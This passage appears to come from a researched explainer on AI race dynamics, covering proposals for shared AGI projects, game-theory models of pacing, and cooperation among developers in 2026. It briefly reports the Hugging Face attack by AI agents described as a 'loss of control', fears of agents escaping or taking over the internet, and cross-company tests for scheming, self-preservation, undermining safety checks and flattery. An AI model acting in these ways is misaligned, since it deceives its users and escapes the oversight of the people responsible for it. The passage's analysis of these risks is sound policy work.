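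MacAskill adapted this arrangement to AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

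| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who joins | European countries and trusted partners | Any country that signs the treaty, ideally including the United States and China | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies |
| Who decides | A board of member countries | Member countries, under voting rules not yet specified | Member countries, with 52% of the equity going to the United States |
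| Who holds the model | The centre, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology | One highly secure facility | The founders, each with part of an encrypted model |
| What happens to outsiders | They can keep competing, and some may join later | They can't buy advanced AI chips | They share in the benefits if they don't train frontier models, and lose all AI-related trade if they do |

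In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Without the second requirement, the United States could end up making major decisions alone too. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but couldn't vote. If they bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%. That is more than two-thirds, but it would still need five other founders to agree. However, MacAskill's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.

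Encrypting the model is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Each founder's leader would also have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so once it was in use the founders would depend mainly on the switches.

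MAGIC and MacAskill's project would also move at very different speeds. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause later. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. His draft treaty lets countries train models outside the project with up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC proposal. So a shared project doesn't have to be slower than a race, although Bostrom saw slower progress as one of its main benefits.

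### Racing, power and security

In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the narrower idea of merging all Western AGI projects into one. They expected this to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race one another, and governments could limit racing between separate companies by regulating them.

They couldn't tell whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. If the United States were 12 months ahead and could build AGI six months sooner by pooling its computing power, its lead would grow to 18 months, and it could pause for longer near the end. But if China responded by pooling its own resources and built AGI nine months sooner, the American lead would shrink to nine months. The merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if its leaders had justified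 the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder.

Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that merging would concentrate power. They expected the American government to work closely with AGI developers either way. But a president would have to divide limited attention among several companies, and would be much more closely involved with a single project. The government and the project would then be less able to restrain each other. Good design could help, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but they had seen no plan that seemed robust enough to control a project once it had enormous power.

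Security could improve, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the project would have government protection. But the project would be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several separate projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson thought a merger was more likely to keep models away from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try. An international project could be harder still to protect. One reader commented on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that it might be impossible to stop the technology spreading from such a project, and that this could be reason enough to reject it.

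Hadshar and Davidson's tentative view that merging would do more harm than good depends on how likely they think disaster from misaligned AI and permanent dictatorship are. They put the risk of the first below 10%. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of that risk but add four percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The merger would be worthwhile if the risk from misaligned AI were 40%, because it would remove eight points, but not if the risk were 10%, because it would remove only two. People who agree about a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to merge.

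Hadshar and Davidson thought the number of projects mattered less than how well people designed and governed them. They suggested two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give competing companies access to models almost as good as its best. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either compromise would probably rely on a competent American government, and a government that couldn't regulate several companies might also struggle to oversee a single project.

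In 2026 MacAskill tentatively favoured an international project. His main reason was that no single country would control superintelligence, since each member would insist on checks to protect itself from the others. He had already moved away from a single project tied closely to one government, the case that Hadshar and Davidson found most worrying. But he still worried about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power, and he thought well-regulated companies might do better on all three.

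### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project shows how a shared project can react to an outside competitor. The publicly funded project began in 1990 and aimed to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. Its consortium came to include 20 centres in six countries, and in 1996 its members agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years at a fraction of the public project's cost. Celera would break the whole genome into millions of fragments and use computers to put them back together. The public centres were first working out where larger pieces belonged, which took longer but made mistakes less likely.

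Within days of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding for the consortium. That autumn the consortium moved its deadline for a finished sequence to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. The following March it brought the draft deadline forward to spring 2000. On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced at the White House that both sides had completed drafts.

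Competition sped up the consortium's plans, but it wasn't the only reason they moved faster. Both sides used new sequencing machines made by Celera's parent company. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led two of the largest public centres, had also suggested a quicker, rougher approach in the mid-1990s.

The draft was much less complete than the sequence the consortium had originally planned. It left out about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes and had about 150,000 gaps. The consortium then returned to the slow work it had put off and declared the project complete in 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule. By its own account, only 341 gaps remained in 2004.

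The two sides shared data very unequally. Celera could download everything the consortium published and used it in its own assembly, but it sold access to its own data and limited how much academics could download for free. Talks about combining their work broke down in early 2000, largely because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years. The two sides made a joint announcement a few months later as a truce, but published separately in 2001. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had restricted with other genes. She found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%, even though they lasted two years at most.

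The consortium didn't prevent a race, because nothing stopped an outsider from starting one. It then put off careful work to go faster, much as the 2013 model would predict. A CERN for AI would have the same weakness, and its openness could help its competitors catch up. MAGIC and MacAskill's plan are meant to avoid this by banning competitors or cutting them off from trade.

The comparison is less useful for judging how bad the result of an AGI race would be. Scientists could correct a poor draft of the genome later, as they could with the hurried protein structures, but this may not be true of AGI. Both sides were also sequencing the same genome, so a win for Celera would still have eventually produced a correct sequence, whereas two developers could build AGIs with very different aims.

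### When the only project fails

A shared project has no rival to notice its mistakes or take over if it fails. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* suggested having one small team write all the software while outside teams study it and get credit for any flaws they find. This could replace some of the criticism that rivals now provide, as long as the project's leaders couldn't dismiss the outside teams.

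Secrecy makes a shared project harder to oversee. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as proof that a huge project can keep secrets, since about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Bostrom, in a 2025 paper on AGI governance, cites it as a warning about weak oversight. Secrecy kept most of the people who might have objected from knowing about the project. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

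### Why companies and countries might stay out

The leading companies would have the most to give up. MAGIC would ban their most important work. MacAskill's plan might appeal to a company that the project hired, because the project would pay for much larger training runs. But the other developers would lose their chance to build AGI, though they could buy non-voting equity in the project.

Intelsat didn't rely on companies to volunteer. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite system, but in 1962 Congress created COMSAT to set up a global one, with half the shares going to AT&T and other communications companies. The government also controlled all the American rockets that could launch satellites, whereas private companies own nearly all advanced AI chips. A government that wanted a shared AGI project would therefore probably have to force companies to take part, pay them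 a great deal, or both. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging all the companies would improve safety but is probably unrealistic. It recommends a treaty banning the most dangerous activities, and then inspections like those of nuclear programmes.

Bostrom now favours an approach that would require less of companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more regulated companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He doubts that an international organisation could keep up with companies, and notes that no such organisation is known to run a frontier AI project.

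Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, for a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is 0.90–0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and people too poor to buy shares would have to rely on governments or charities to buy them for them.

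Shareholding could also make rivals less hostile, because anyone who owns part of a competitor would lose less if that competitor won. But Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. With several companies, the race would continue, and if one held back a harmful product, another might sell it.

A shared project could also start a race with the countries it leaves out. MAGIC's export controls might slow them, but as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model would take less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit, which would mean monitoring more and more computers. And if MAGIC paused for years awaiting a proof of safety, a secret project could overtake it by making steady progress.

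MacAskill would rather give outsiders a reason to cooperate. He would set aside 10% of the equity for countries that keep to the rules, half divided equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would receive less than 1% in return for giving up its own attempt to build AGI. It could join and buy more, but even buying all 23% on sale would leave it with less than a quarter of the equity, too little to block a two-thirds vote by itself. China might still accept the deal to avoid losing AI-related trade. But if its leaders expected AGI to decide the balance of power, they could easily conclude that they would be safer building their own.

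## When would rivals slow down without being made to?

Governments would probably have to force or pay the leading companies to join a shared project. But rivals might slow down while staying separate if each expected the others to do the same. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Economists have tried to work out when companies that care only about their own profits would do it.

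### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Cooperation here means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else.

Suppose a developer believes its rival will be careful with probability p. The developer gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it races, and d if both race. It should be careful if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Each of the five conditions makes being careful more attractive by changing one of these five values.

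In the stag hunt with a 60% risk of disaster, a = 50, b = 0, c = 40 and d = 20, so p has to be above two-thirds. The table shows how a change of 10 in any one payoff would lower that threshold.

| Condition | Example from AI | Change | Lowest p for care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Outsiders confirm that a rival really does test its models for months | p rises | 67% |
| Shared upside | Hospitals buy more AI from every company once AI has a good safety record | a rises to 60 | 50% |
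| Low exposure | Large customers refuse untested models, so a careful company keeps most of its business when a rival rushes | b rises to 10 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Better tools shorten a safety test from two months to a week, so skipping it saves little time | c falls to 30 | 50% |
| Shared downside | An accident at one company would make the public distrust them all | d falls to 10 | 50% |

Most real measures would change several of these at once. Customers who refuse untested models, for example, also make it less profitable to race alone.

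Some of these conditions don't help in a prisoner's dilemma. More trust makes no difference, and lower exposure or a worse shared downside can't make joint care stable, because they change a developer's payoff only when its rival races. For joint care to be stable, developers must gain more from being careful together or less from racing alone.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. When the European Union restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors couldn't sell their products there. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, because an accident at one plant could harm every company.

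Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider this institute more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish companies. If so, even voluntary cooperation may depend partly on an authority that can force companies to comply.

### Four ways to encourage it

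From these conditions, Askell and colleagues derived four strategies:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that rivals have less in common than they really do.
- Work together on shared research problems, for instance by building datasets for safety research or developing ways to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended.
- Open more of AI development to outsiders, for instance by explaining decisions about releases, letting visitors into the laboratory or paying people who find flaws.
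- Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, the law or early access to the newest computing hardware.

Joint research can make safety work cheaper for everyone, which reduces the advantage of skipping it. Joint research also shows each company what the others are working on. Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness in small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one step.

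They thought all four strategies would do substantial good and were unlikely to do much harm. That seems too optimistic about the first strategy. A company that learns its rival is careless, or that the danger is smaller than it had feared, becomes less willing to hold back. Openness can also do harm if it shows a leader that someone is close behind, as in the 2013 race model.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged simplifying the problem. They treated care as a yes-or-no choice and assumed that companies know when they are cutting corners and that each can tell whether the other is keeping its word. In practice, a company could mistake a rival's honest error for a betrayal and start racing in response.

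### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask how dangerous AI would have to be before companies preferred to slow down. They model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment.

A safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

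The hazard rate is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.20 a year, the chance of a disaster is 18% within one year (1 − e^(−0.2)) and 63% within five.

Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace.

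Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and the firms discount future profits at 0.25 a year. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, or 0.20 a year. If both pace, rising exactly as fast as the safety threshold, their profits grow half as fast, at 0.10. A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate k is worth 1/(0.25 + hazard − k) today, which gives these values from the threshold:

| | Hazard when racing | Value to each firm |
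| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | – | 1/(0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7 |
| Both race | 0.20 | 1/(0.25 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 4 |
| Both race | 0.05 | 1/(0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20) = 10 |

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10, to the growth rate of profits. Both firms therefore prefer pacing if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.10 a year. In the full model, the hazard can rise as the firms get further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the varying hazard.

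At a hazard of 0.05, both firms would rather race, although this gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They accept this risk because in the model they can lose only their own profits. Everyone else could lose far more in a disaster, so the firms may be happy with a race that is terrible for the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about any of this wider harm.

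Faster progress in safety research can also make a slowdown more likely by reducing what firms give up. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would be worth 11.1 and the cutoff would fall to 0.04, so firms facing a hazard of 0.05 would prefer to pace.

### Three levels of risk

Even if both firms prefer pacing, neither may want to slow down first. If a leading firm paces while its rival races, its own slower progress reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 0.25. If both pace, the rival's slower progress adds back (1 − g)β, or 0.15, so the leading firm's profit growth falls by only 0.10.

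This gives two cutoffs. The table shows what Fudenberg and Koh found when each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
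| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

Below 0.10, both firms prefer the race, as in Deadlock. Between 0.10 and 0.25, they are in a stag hunt. At 0.20, for example, both would be better off pacing, but both race if each expects the other to race whatever happens.

In the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may give up its lead by waiting. Between the cutoffs, the firms can also sustain pacing through the threat that if either speeds up, both will race permanently. No outsider has to enforce this, because each firm would lose more from the resulting race than it would gain by starting it.

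Above 0.25, a firm with a lead would rather pace for a while even if its rival always raced. This rules out only the equilibrium in which both firms always race, so it doesn't guarantee that they will stay at the threshold.

The firms' starting point matters too, because a system that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. Suppose two evenly matched firms have passed the threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.20. They do better by pausing only if safety can catch up within about two years. If it would take longer, they would give up too much growth while the danger continued, so both keep racing. Rivals could therefore miss their chance to slow down by waiting too long.

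Firms that cooperate may not choose the safest way. At a hazard of 0.20, the example meets Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for another equilibrium, in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen immediately what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can't close if both race from then on.

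In the example, with a hazard of 0.20 and a lag of one year, pacing is worth 6.7 and cheating is worth 4.6, so neither firm cheats. Pacing remains an equilibrium for lags of up to 5.9 years at that hazard, but only up to about 11 months at a hazard of 0.12. Above 0.25 the firms can sustain pacing with any lag, and below 0.10 they can't sustain it at all. The parameters are invented, so these times aren't forecasts, but they show that secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

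If the lag is too long, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

They also assume that a hidden model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an internal research model, shows that this isn't always true.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so information helps them enforce cooperation. Ignorance is safest in the 2013 race model, but teams in that model choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to a rival's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

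A public ranking that shows two companies nearly level might speed up their race if neither intends to slow down. If both were already willing to slow down, the same ranking could reassure each that the other wasn't cheating.

### Stopping for good

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so", he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

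If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop eventually, but perhaps much later than they would like. With the same α and β as before, and a hazard that rises steadily as the technology advances, two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop when the hazard reached 0.20 a year, because their profits grow at 0.20 when they advance together. Without an agreement, they would continue until the hazard reached 0.50, because if one firm stopped before then, the other's profits would grow at 0.50 and it would carry on alone.

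A company that can resume work risks much less by slowing down first, since it can start racing again if its rival doesn't follow. This suggests that companies would find a temporary pause easier to sustain than a permanent stop.

If firms learn only slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens. If they learn quickly, they always stop in the end, but each wants the other to stop first, so both go somewhat too far.

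Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They consider a case where the danger is already high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

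When rivals trust each other moderately, a modest improvement in monitoring can discourage them from stopping, even if a large one would help. If a firm will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

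### How much the contest adds

Gan separates the reasons AI laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory would accept the delay. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over time. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

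In his main example, which has three laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points.

| Reason for not waiting | Reduction needed per month of delay |
| --- | --- |
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25 points |
| Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50 points |
| Waiting reduces its chance of winning the prize | 7.5 points |

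Under a common rule, only the first reason remains, so the laboratories are willing to delay for a much smaller gain in safety. They take 69 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human scientists. Racing laboratories take 18 months, and laboratories that aren't racing but have no common rule take 55.

Gan inferred the 7.5 points rather than measuring them. He assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power to make AI more capable, then set the strength of the contest to match. If real laboratories hurry for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety, his method wrongly attributes that hurry to the contest.

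Removing the contest first would eliminate 91% of the extra risk from racing, but removing it when each laboratory already counts all the danger it adds would eliminate only 39%. The contest and the uncounted danger reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

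In this example, if one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three laboratories.

Racing also reduces the benefit of more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories would raise the share used for capabilities from 50% to 75%, because going fast would be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common pace.

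Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise if the danger is high enough. The results differ largely because each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one level of research and sticks to it, so none can respond if another breaks its promise. Whether real companies could slow down voluntarily depends a great deal on how quickly they would notice a rival speeding up and what they could do about it.

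### What the models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms have the same abilities and interests, even when one is temporarily ahead. Roussel and colleagues instead model two states with unequal abilities, and find cases in which the stronger one would rather pause but the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. A company that is behind might also see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. If there are more than two companies, one that never agreed to slow down could overtake those that did.

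In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real company that paused could move staff and computers to safety work, which would shorten the wait. But if researchers can study the worst problems only in the most capable systems, as Anthropic has argued, slowing down would also slow the safety work.

The firms also know how high the hazard is and where the threshold lies, whereas real companies disagree about both. In the example above, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.08 would value racing at 7.7 and pacing at 6.7, so it would race even if its rival believed the hazard was 0.20.

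The race also has no finish line. Profits grow smoothly with capability, so a firm that falls behind can still hurt a cheating rival by racing. That retaliation would come too late if one developer suddenly pulled far ahead, as Yudkowsky feared.

Fudenberg and Koh show that racing and pacing can both be stable at the same level of danger, but they don't show how firms could get from one to the other. Before safety had fallen too far behind, each company already racing would have to become confident that the others were about to slow down.

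## What have rival developers agreed to do together?

Rivals that are already racing can start cooperating without slowing down. They can share safety research, warn one another about incidents, test one another's models, adopt common standards, promise to share their profits, or pause together. These options are listed roughly from least to most demanding for a developer. The leading companies have done a fair amount of the less demanding kinds of cooperation, but by early December 2026 they had announced no joint agreement to go more slowly.

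### Sharing research and warnings

A developer gives up little by sharing safety research if it makes rivals safer without making them faster, but research that does only the first is hard to separate out. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to trust METR for much of its conclusion.

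An incident report mainly helps developers that haven't had the same accident yet. Suppose each of five developers has one incident to report. Reporting it does the developer 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and legal trouble, and spares each of the other four 1 unit. No developer would report voluntarily, but if all five do, each loses 3 and gains 4. Incidents can lead to lawsuits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

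The companies already have a channel for warnings in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to try to stop Chinese developers from using "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor extracts results from a better model to improve its own.

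These warnings are easy to share because every member loses when outsiders copy its models and none has to admit a failure of its own. We can't tell from them whether the same companies would warn one another that their own agents had escaped.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI published its results that August and called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI had tested whether Claude models put the developer's instructions above a user's, resisted "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), made things up, or schemed against the people using them.

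Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well at following the right instructions but were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models often declined to answer when they might be wrong. OpenAI's models answered more questions but invented more facts, especially when they couldn't search the web.

Anthropic looked for flattery, willingness to help with dangerous requests, self-preservation and attempts to undermine safety checks. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about as well behaved as its own models but was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

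Each company published faults in the other's products that the other's own staff might have missed or played down. But both gave up little, because they tested only models that customers could already use and didn't have to reveal what they were building next. They would have learned more by testing unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The exercise also didn't end their commercial conflict. Mezha notes that earlier the same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

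### Common standards

The Information has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to develop standards for AI agents together. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for safety practices that the industry would develop alongside government oversight, which they said could prevent a race to the bottom (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). A common standard is most burdensome for the developers that fall furthest short of it. Those that already meet it may even gain, because their rivals have to catch up.

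That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. But airlines and manufacturers share the results of public accident investigations. Lehane gave no terms that would let an outsider check whether the three companies were complying.

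Practices can also spread without an agreement, for example through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

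### Promising to share extreme profits

Under the windfall clause, which came up at the 2019 Foresight meeting, an AI company commits in advance to donate a large part of any profits too big to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. No company has earned such profits yet. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm done by the technology that produced the profits.

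Suppose a company promises to donate 20% of any annual profits above 1% of the world's economic output. If world output is $100 trillion, the promise covers profits above $1 trillion, so a company that earned $3 trillion would donate $400 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of earning that much when it signs, the expected cost is $4 billion. Signing is therefore much cheaper before anyone knows who will win. But the winner would have an enormous incentive to break its word, so the promise would have to be legally binding.

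A windfall clause reduces how much a developer gains by winning. That alone didn't end the race in the first payoff table, but the result changes if disaster also harms the developers in a way that the clause doesn't reduce.

Keep the 20% risk from that table, but suppose that a disaster costs each developer 100, whoever causes it.

| A's expected payoff | Without the clause | Winner donates half |
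| --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 50 | 25 |
| Only A races | 60 | 20 |
| Both race | 20 | 0 |
| Only B races | −20 | −20 |

Without the clause, developer A does best by racing, whatever developer B does. With it, A does better by being careful if B is careful too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The clause can therefore slow down developers that expect to suffer in a disaster, but not those that think only about the prize.

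OpenAI's original cap on its investors' returns worked in a similar way, but the company dropped it when such returns had become much more likely.

### Pausing together after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that one developer's failed safety test should stop the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
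2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the danger and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes once it meets an agreed safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

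The scheme changes what a developer can expect its rivals to do when it pauses. Suppose a company leads by six weeks and finds a danger that will take ten weeks to fix. It would end up four weeks behind if it paused alone, but it would keep its lead if everyone paused, so it would have much less reason to ignore the danger.

But the company could also avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly. A shared auditor would help, since the company couldn't choose an easier test. Rivals may also resent stopping over a danger someone else created. If five developers each fail one test a year and each failure stops everyone for ten weeks, they could spend 50 weeks of the year paused. Alaga and Schuett limit the pause to related work, so less work would stop, but developers would then have to agree on what counts as related.

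When Anthropic called for such a pause in June 2026, nobody had set up the systems needed to carry it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* says a pause would need a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for when progress was too fast, and an organisation with the authority to call a halt.

### The 2026 campaign to slow down

The first large appeal came from the companies' own staff. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help plan a slowdown in AI development. The signatures suggest that many people at rival companies would accept slower development, but employees don't decide how fast their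 companies develop AI.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei adopted the idea and the name. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that more capable agents that behaved just as badly could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

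He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers couldn't learn much about those dangers by studying them. He thought researchers now could, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has used the same argument for building frontier models, and it implies that a slowdown can come too early to be useful.

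Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside assessors continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
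- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

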